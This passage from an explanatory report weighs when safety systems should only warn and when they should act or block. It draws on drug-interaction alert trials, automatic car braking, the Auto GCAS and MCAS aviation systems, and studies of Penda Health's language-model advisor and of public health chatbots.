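| Desired response with the new alert | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
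| Desired response in the comparison group | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
| Adjusted odds of an undesired response, relative to the comparison group | 1.22 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.16) | 0.12 (95% interval 0.045 to 0.33) |

Requiring a response had no detectable benefit, while the block had a large effect. However, neither trial compared a dismissible alert with a block for the same pair of drugs, so some of the difference between their results may come from the drugs or the comparison groups.

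The antibiotic trial's method of counting responses could also have distorted its result in either direction. It counted only what happened within 10 minutes, so a pharmacist who telephoned an hour later could have changed a prescription without affecting the 13.5 percent. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses to the block were new orders for warfarin. Some of those clinicians may have first stopped the antibiotic, as the alert instructed, and then ordered warfarin again.

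The block also delayed treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. A review of their records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the comparison group, because it was so sure the block would work.

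It is hard to say whether the board was right to stop the trial. Without the block, about 26 of the 194 orders would have had the desired response at the comparison group's rate, so the block changed roughly 85 responses, or 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment it delayed. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so the block delayed treatment for about 1 in 13 of them. The trial did not measure how many serious bleeds the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar consider it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Bell and colleagues count the trial among those in which alerts improved prescribing, but not among those in which patients did better.

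Penn Medicine, which runs the two hospitals, reported that about 300 of its patients a year received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's call instead of the block.

### When a block does more good than harm

A simple rule weighs these two harms. Let q be the share of overridden alerts that were right, meaning that the operator should have heeded them. Blocking is worthwhile if

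q × (harm from ignoring a real hazard) > (1 − q) × (harm from blocking a sound action)

The rule uses only overridden alerts because a block changes nothing when the operator would have heeded the alert anyway. In the Harvard study of drug-interaction alerts, reviewers judged 31.8 percent of overrides inappropriate. With q = 0.318, the harm from ignoring a real hazard must be more than

0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.1

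times the harm from blocking a sound action. The required ratio would be 19 if only 5 percent of overridden alerts were right, and a quarter if 80 percent were.

The harm from ignoring a real hazard and the harm from blocking a sound action are both averages. Many dangerous drug combinations injure only a small share of the patients who receive them, so the average harm from ignoring a real hazard is usually much smaller than the worst case the alert describes. The average harm from blocking a sound action includes cases like Meehl's broken leg, in which the operator has a good reason to depart from the advice but the system cannot detect that reason.

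An average q can hide large differences between types of alert. Suppose clinicians override 500 type A alerts and 500 type B alerts. If 300 of the type A alerts were right but only 18 of the type B alerts were, q is 0.318 overall. Suppose also that ignoring a real hazard causes 3 units of harm and blocking a sound action causes 1.

| What the hospital blocks | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
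|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 954 | 682 | 272 |
| Type A only | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| Type B only | 54 | 482 | −428 |

Blocking everything passes the test, but the harm of blocking type B cancels most of the benefit of blocking type A. A hospital should therefore apply the rule to each type of alert separately.

### Why q changes once blocking begins

Reviewers usually estimate q while operators are still free to override. Once a system starts to block actions, operators adapt and attempt a different mix of them.

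Clinicians may stop placing orders that they know the software will refuse. If they mostly give up unsound orders, the orders that remain are mostly sound and q falls. They may instead rely on the block to catch errors and check less themselves, which sends more unsound orders to the software and raises q. They also learn which exceptions the software accepts. An exception makes the block more accurate if only clinicians with sound reasons use it, but once an accepted reason is known, anyone can type it in.

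In the antibiotic trial, the share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the block may have begun to lose its effect. The share would also decline if clinicians had learned not to attempt unsound orders, because they would no longer trigger the alert. The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

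The distinction matters when deciding whether to keep the block. Suppose 318 of the same 1,000 overrides were unsound, and clinicians stop attempting 200 of those unsound orders after the block begins. Of the 800 orders they still attempt, 118 are unsound, so q falls to about 15 percent and the required ratio rises to 5.8. With a real ratio of 3, the block now seems to do more harm than good.

But if clinicians avoid those 200 orders only because of the block, the orders will return when the hospital removes it, and the original calculation still applies. If clinicians have learned that the combination is dangerous, the hospital can return to a soft alert and keep most of the benefit. The right value of q is the share that would be unsound *without* the block, and the hospital cannot measure that from records made under the block.

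A hospital can estimate that share by leaving the block off for a random group of clinicians, as the Philadelphia trial did. Strom told HealthExec that software which changes treatment can have side effects and needs evaluation, as drugs do.

### Automatic braking in cars

Cars provide much larger comparisons between warning and acting. Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is closing on the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking normally gives the same warning, then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

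*Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's evidence summary for IIHS, gives the results of the institute's 2017 study of rear-end crashes, and *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2018) adds its figures for crashes with injuries. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which pools data from carmakers and the US government, made the same comparison across 93 vehicle models in *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022).

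| Study | Rear-end crashes | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2017 | All | 27% | 50% |
| IIHS, 2017 | With injuries | 20% | 56% |
| PARTS, 2022 | All | 16% | 49% |
| PARTS, 2022 | With injuries | 19% | 53% |

If cars that only warn the driver detect hazards as well as cars that brake automatically, their drivers avoid between a third and about half as many crashes. In the formula for averted harm, that fraction is a rough estimate of h × t, the chance that the driver heeds the warning and responds correctly in time. The estimate may be too low, because cars with automatic braking may also have better sensors.

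PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) has the latest figures, drawn from data for 98 million vehicles. Cars with automatic braking had 49.1 percent fewer rear-end crashes, and 55.3 percent fewer with a moderate or worse injury. The reduction in all rear-end crashes rose from 45.5 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. There is no new figure for warning alone, because too few recent models have a warning without braking.

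These studies may miss some of the harm from unnecessary braking. To adjust for differences in how much people drive, the partnership compares how often each group of cars hits the car in front with how often it is hit from behind. This method assumes that automatic braking does not affect how often a car is hit from behind, but a car that brakes for no reason could be hit that way. If automatic braking raised such crashes by 10 percent, the true reduction in the crashes it is meant to prevent would be about 44 percent instead of 49, and the extra crashes would further reduce the net benefit. The partnership cites comparisons based on miles driven to support its assumption.

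Authority adds much less when sensing is poor. The same 2025 analysis found that braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by only 8.5 percent. IIHS found a larger reduction, 27 percent, in pedestrian crashes, but Mueller notes that these systems can struggle to detect people in the dark.

Automatic braking at junctions has similar gaps. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) describes closed-course tests of four new car models. All four avoided every crash in a standard left-turn test, but three failed to prevent a collision when another vehicle turned into their path. One also did not respond when its driver turned left without signalling. All four cars had the power to brake, but they could use it only when their software recognised the danger.

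Giving the system authority over steering has a smaller benefit. Lane departure warning alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which a single car left the road, while warning combined with steering assistance reduced them by about 5 percent. How often drivers keep the systems on may explain part of the difference. In a study Mueller cites of cars arriving at dealerships, 57 percent of those with lane warning alone had it switched on, compared with 93 percent for automatic braking. A sleeping driver may not respond to a warning even when it is on.

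Drivers who get a warning can sometimes do nearly as well as automatic braking. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* reports that trucks with either a warning system or automatic braking lost more than half their speed between the system's activation and the impact. The finding covers only crashes that still happened, so it does not show that the two systems prevent equally many crashes.

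### Recovering a jet when the pilot cannot

Some operators cannot respond to any warning. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, or become so disoriented that the aircraft seems level when it is diving. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) automatically flies the aircraft away from the ground.

The system, which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed with Lockheed Martin, compares the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map, according to AFRL. It projects the aircraft's path and begins a recovery at the last instant that would still avoid the ground. The pilot does not need to do anything but can override the recovery, Defence Blog notes.

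Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Between 1992 and 2004, before the system existed, 34 F-16s flew into the ground and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. Counting a save requires a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easier to accept for an unconscious pilot than for one who might have pulled up late.

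False activations are rare because the recovery starts only at the last instant. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and a system that took over early would interrupt many sound manoeuvres. By the last instant, nearly every pilot who intended to pull up has done so, and most of those who have not are in trouble. In terms of the blocking rule, waiting raises q. Automatic braking also benefits from giving the driver time to respond first, though waiting leaves less distance to stop.

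The ground is also an unusually easy hazard for Auto GCAS to sense, because it does not move and the software already has a map of it. The same laboratory developed a separate system for avoiding collisions with other aircraft, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

### MCAS and the faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system that could move the aircraft's nose automatically in response to a single faulty reading. The aircraft's large engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up, and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS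 used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain raised it with a switch on the control column, but each use of the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again a few seconds later. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

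A wrong reading from the same sensor would have done far less damage if the system had only warned the pilots. Comparing the two sensors would also have revealed the fault. Suppose each sensor independently gives a falsely high reading on 1 flight in 100,000. A system that uses one sensor acts wrongly on 1 flight in 100,000, while one that needs both to agree does so on about 1 in 10 billion. The two-sensor system gives no protection on the roughly 2 flights in 100,000 when either sensor is wrong, but this is a small loss because aircraft rarely need that protection. The improvement is smaller in practice, since a single cause such as ice can affect both sensors.

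An override protects people only if the operator can work out that it is needed and use it in time. Crews could override MCAS by using two switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and a different crew had done this to land the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor also set off other warnings that the crew had to interpret. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they struggled to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

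A wrong action by MCAS was also much more dangerous than one by Auto GCAS, because an unneeded MCAS push after take-off sent an airliner towards the ground, while an unneeded Auto GCAS recovery usually takes a fighter away from it.

Missing data can make prescribing software act wrongly too. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for another group of drugs that prevent clots, 16 of 243 alerts were false because the data were incomplete. Clinicians could dismiss those alerts, but a hard stop would have needlessly held up 16 prescriptions.

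### Designs between advice and full control

Boeing's repair left MCAS in place but narrowed its power. The revised system compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Limiting what the system can do reduces the harm from errors nobody anticipated, as well as from the known fault.

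A time limit can do something similar for a block. In the antibiotic trial, two patients waited three days for a drug they needed. A hospital could instead hold an order for an hour and release it unless a pharmacist objects. This would suit drugs where delay is the greater danger. If one wrong dose could kill, the hold should stay until somebody checks the order.

Asking a second person to decide can be worthwhile even when an automatic block is not. Suppose again that 318 of 1,000 overrides are unsound, but that ignoring a real hazard is only twice as harmful as blocking a sound action. Suppose also that a pharmacist who reviews each override decides correctly 90 percent of the time, and that each review is a tenth as harmful as blocking a sound action.

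| Response to the 1,000 overrides | Harm prevented | Harm from blocked sound actions | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | 636 | 682 | 0 | −46 |
| Pharmacist decides | 572 | 68 | 100 | 404 |

The review would be worthwhile as long as the pharmacist's decisions were right more than about 59 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees only the same incomplete record as the software may not do much better, so the clinician needs a quick way to explain the patient's circumstances.

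The reviewer's own authority matters too. In the comparison arm of the antibiotic trial, pharmacists could only advise the clinician, but in the other arm most clinicians who wanted both drugs had to go through a pharmacist. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a trial of a milder arrangement, in which the alert includes a button that sends the prescription to a specialist pharmacist. This makes it easy to get help but leaves the decision to ask with the prescriber, who may be least likely to ask when wrongly confident.

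An organisation can also widen a system's authority in stages. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of mild topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the doctor reviews each decision after the system has made it, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

The biggest change comes after the hundredth patient, when doctors can no longer stop a mistake before it reaches the patient and can only correct it afterwards. A clean record over 100 patients is limited evidence for making that change, since the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. A serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in either stage, so the short list of mild treatments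 may protect patients more than the reviews do.

A doctor's approval is also better evidence if the doctor chose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Weekly samples can be slow to reveal a problem. If 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and the doctor checks a tenth of them, the system will issue about 1,000 prescriptions, 10 of them wrong, for each mistake the doctor has a chance to find. An organisation that relies on such samples should decide in advance how many errors would make it require a doctor's approval before each prescription again.

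## Language models that check clinicians' written notes

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has an AI advisor with little authority and incomplete sensing. The advisor, AI Consult, uses a language model to look for mistakes in the notes clinicians type during visits. It can interrupt the clinician but cannot stop a prescription. Its effects are probably the best measured of any advisor of its kind, because researchers have compared tens of thousands of visits with and without it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present.

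### From typed notes to a coloured signal

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends a clinician's notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. This is a soft alert, because the clinician can acknowledge it without changing the plan.

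The model has only the patient information that staff have recorded, but it can prompt the clinician to find out more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged the raised heart rate that staff had recorded and advised checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

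Gaps in the notes can also produce false reassurance. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians used an earlier version of the system. The doctors found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4 percent of the responses. One response included a statement that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration. A clinician who forgot to check for dehydration could mistake that statement for an examination finding.

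### When to check, and how strictly

Clinicians had to press a button to use the earlier version. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months, but that some clinicians did not consult the tool when a case seemed familiar. Penda therefore designed the next version, introduced in January 2025, to run automatically.

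The designers then had to decide when the model should check notes. They first considered doing so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field gives earlier advice based on less complete notes. In testing, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the next, half-written field, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Engineers fixed this by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks.

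Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so even good advice came too late. Penda coached them to type during the visit. It also had to speed up the software, because responses slowed when many clinicians used it at once.

AI Consult's designers tuned its alerts by changing the written instructions to the model, which define each colour and give examples. The system has no numerical threshold to adjust. They made missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, which produced far too many. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required much more detailed notes than was practical in these clinics, so the designers relaxed the rule.

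An alert about missing vital signs shows the clinician that the model lacks information, much as the sepsis software COMPOSER labels some cases indeterminate. This works only for gaps that the designers anticipated or the model can detect. If a patient mentions an unusual symptom and the clinician does not type it, the notes may look complete.

### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues tested the automatic version in a study of 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at 15 clinics access to it. For the others, the software ran but hid its alerts, so the researchers could see what those clinicians would have been shown. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access.

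From March, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, 13 percent fewer treatment errors and 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff were among the authors.

The tool had less effect in its first month, when treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved. Penda then began coaching them and showing them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues', which in effect gave the alerts some authority that the software lacked. The share of visits that ended with a red signal fell to about 20 percent, compared with 40 percent for clinicians without the tool.

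The size of the improvement in care is uncertain. The published figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35 percent of visits and treatment errors in about 57 percent. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that these unusually high error rates, and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reductions. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance. Their disagreement adds noise but should not favour either group, because the raters did not know which clinicians had the tool.

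Differences in the notes could favour the clinicians who had the tool. By the end of the study, they were typing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others, and a doctor may find fewer faults in a fuller record even if the care was the same. The reduction in faults was largest for history-taking, where the quality of care is hardest to separate from the quality of the notes.

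Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the records, and those ratings showed a larger fall in treatment errors, of 19 to 22 percent. They acknowledge that the larger fall may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians who learn to satisfy one language model will probably also score well with another.

The colours did correspond to the doctors' ratings of diagnosis and treatment, though not to their ratings of the choice of tests.

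| Last signal for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Doctors still found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the last signal for treatment was green, though some of those judgements may have been too strict.

Staff filed seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three cases, the tool produced alerts that the clinician did not follow or perhaps did not see. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen levels, died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always display. In another three cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In the seventh, either the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left too soon. Seven cases are too few to show which kind of failure is most common. Korom and colleagues found no case in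 which the tool's advice created a new danger.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits. They defined treatment failure as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. The doctors who classified these events did not know which patients' clinicians had the tool.

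Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight increase in failures.

The raw and adjusted results can show opposite effects because the patients with and without the tool were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 and 1,088. The table shows how this could happen with two imaginary clinics. The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each.

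| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 56 of 3,500 (1.6%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,500 (2.1%) |

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. The trial's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than if each clinic had been estimated separately, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

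The records improved more clearly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes each had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating with the tool as without it.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered 71.6 percent of their decisions unjustified.

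Most of the decisions not to comply fully therefore seem to have been mistakes. Even if the panel had considered all 195 cases of full compliance unjustified, 521 of the other 805 decisions, or 65 percent, would still have been unjustified. In the Harvard study of drug-interaction alerts, by contrast, reviewers considered about two-thirds of overrides appropriate.

But advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. The panel also judged from the records, so it could not consider good reasons for ignoring advice that the clinician had not written down. A clinician who sees a child drinking happily may ignore advice to assess dehydration, and in the records this looks like neglect.

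Clinicians may also learn from experience that they can ignore red alerts safely. In the 2025 study, at least 35 percent of visits started with a red signal. If the trial had a similar rate, and about 2 percent of its visits ended in treatment failure, then at most about 6 percent of visits with a red signal ended in failure. A clinician who ignored every alert would usually see nothing go wrong within two weeks.

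Clinicians using the earlier, button-operated version seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good advice. They fully or partly adopted 58 percent of the potentially harmful recommendations, whereas helpful advice reduced only 22 percent of the risks in their original notes. This comparison may exaggerate their trust in bad advice. Researchers audited the cases that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. In such cases, a clinician who changed nothing would count as following harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan.

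### Why better records did not clearly lead to better outcomes

Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent, a much larger effect than the 2025 study suggested. Even if every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13 percent of those errors, the rate would fall only from 2 to 1.74 percent.

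For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

n = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The factor of 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for similarities among patients who see the same clinician.

| Reduction in failures | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as the trial was designed to detect | 1.00% | 7,000 |
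| 23%, the trial's best estimate | 1.54% | 39,000 |
| 13%, if all failures come from treatment errors | 1.74% | 128,000 |
| 6.5%, if half of them do | 1.87% | 530,000 |

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, about 139,000 patients. The last row may be the most realistic, because many illnesses get better or worse whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care concerns conditions that clear up by themselves. The table also suggests that chance may have made the trial's best estimate too favourable, since 23 percent is larger than the earlier reduction in errors.

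Partial compliance probably also reduced the benefit, but it is a less complete explanation. If partly following advice gives half the benefit of fully following it, clinicians obtained about 48 percent of what the red alerts offered, so full compliance would roughly double the benefit. That would increase the reduction in failures from the 13 percent in the table to about 26 percent, which would still take a trial of about 30,000 patients to detect reliably.

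The notes may also have improved more than the care. AI Consult's feedback and the doctors' ratings of the records were both based on what the clinician had written, and clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. Copying in a suggestion to advise the patient about warning signs improves the written plan even if the clinician never gives the advice. Likewise, the monitoring that prescribers promised in the Harvard study often did not happen.

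More specific measures of care in the trial give this explanation some support. The researchers detected no improvement in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria treatment, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, but some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient to run. This suggests that clinicians changed more than their notes, but the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

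Better treatment might make the tool score worse on some measures. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinician who correctly withholds an antibiotic may therefore see more patients go elsewhere.

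Treatment failure was rare, which is enough to explain why the trial did not detect a benefit. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in the records reflects better care. Researchers could learn more by comparing the notes with laboratory results, pharmacy dispensing records and recordings of consultations.

### Newer models and larger trials

OpenAI has since superseded GPT-4o with more capable models. A better model could catch more of the treatment errors that received green ticks and give less harmful advice. It would still lack unrecorded facts, and clinicians might be no more willing to follow its advice, since they often disregarded advice that was already sound. An assistant that listens to the consultation, like the one tested with family doctors in Spain, could pick up symptoms that the clinician did not type, but it would still miss a murmur that only the clinician could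 hear.

Studies from elsewhere have not established whether such tools help patients. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) reviewed studies published up to 2025 and described the effects on clinical decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain. Another review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, included 11 studies, only five of which reported patient outcomes.

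PATH, the nonprofit organisation that sponsored the Kenyan trial, has started other trials. Its *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a telephone service that lets rural health workers ask a language model questions. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* reports that community health workers in Rwanda are testing a model built into their electronic records.

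A much larger rollout could provide enough patients to measure a modest benefit. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028. Penda's clinics each receive about 25,000 visits a year. If the new clinics were a tenth as busy, they would receive 2.5 million visits a year in total. Introducing the tools in a random order would let researchers compare clinics that had them with clinics still waiting, though following up enough patients would be expensive.

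## Chatbots that advise the public from what users tell them

AI Consult works from notes that a trained clinician types. When members of the public ask a chatbot about their symptoms, they are the operators who receive the advice and decide what to do. In most cases, they are also the chatbot's only source of information.

An exchange with a health chatbot can fail at several points. The user chooses which symptoms to mention and how to describe them. The chatbot asks for more information or fills the gaps with assumptions, then gives advice. The user has to interpret the advice and decide whether to follow it. Unlike a parking sensor, though, a chatbot can extend its coverage by asking questions.

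### Where the Oxford conversations went wrong

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested the whole exchange between users and chatbots in a randomised study, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people each received a medical scenario written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They were asked to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model, and the others used any method they liked, usually a search engine.

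Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the models the full scenario, they identified the condition 95 percent of the time and the right action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35 percent of the time and the right action about 44 percent of the time. People who used search tools identified the condition more than 40 percent of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users, who also did not choose better actions than this comparison group.

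If users had passed on every detail and accepted the model's answer, they would have reached the correct diagnosis about 95 percent of the time. In their actual conversations, they therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the correct diagnoses the models could have provided. Better conversations would have helped users less in choosing what to do, because the models often chose the wrong action even with all the facts.

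About half of the mistakes seem to have begun with what users typed, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the full details would probably have pointed to gallstones. Later in the exchange, the models often mixed good and poor suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart, and some users ignored a correct diagnosis.

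Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got advice to seek immediate medical help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine. The researchers do not know why the answers differed so much, but only the first description included the sudden onset, which is a classic warning sign of a bleed.

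Blaming only users for these omissions would be unfair, because doctors spend years learning which details matter. Bean asks whether the model should share the responsibility by prompting users for the relevant details.

The participants were also describing invented illnesses, and people may describe their own differently. A real patient might leave out more, without the relevant facts written down, but could also answer questions that the scenario did not cover. The models date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, but if the earlier rate was very low, they could still leave many questions unasked.

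Users do not always follow a chatbot's advice, and few check it against a second source, which might reveal an omission. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 48 percent of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information followed the advice and 19 percent cross-checked it.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

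OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it judged urgency. They gave it 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and reported on the 960 responses in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). In 52 percent of emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the doctors who had classified the cases.

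That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two illnesses. The chatbot under-rated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about these four. Across all six illnesses, it under-rated the emergency in 17 percent of responses, but this figure also depends on which illnesses the researchers chose.

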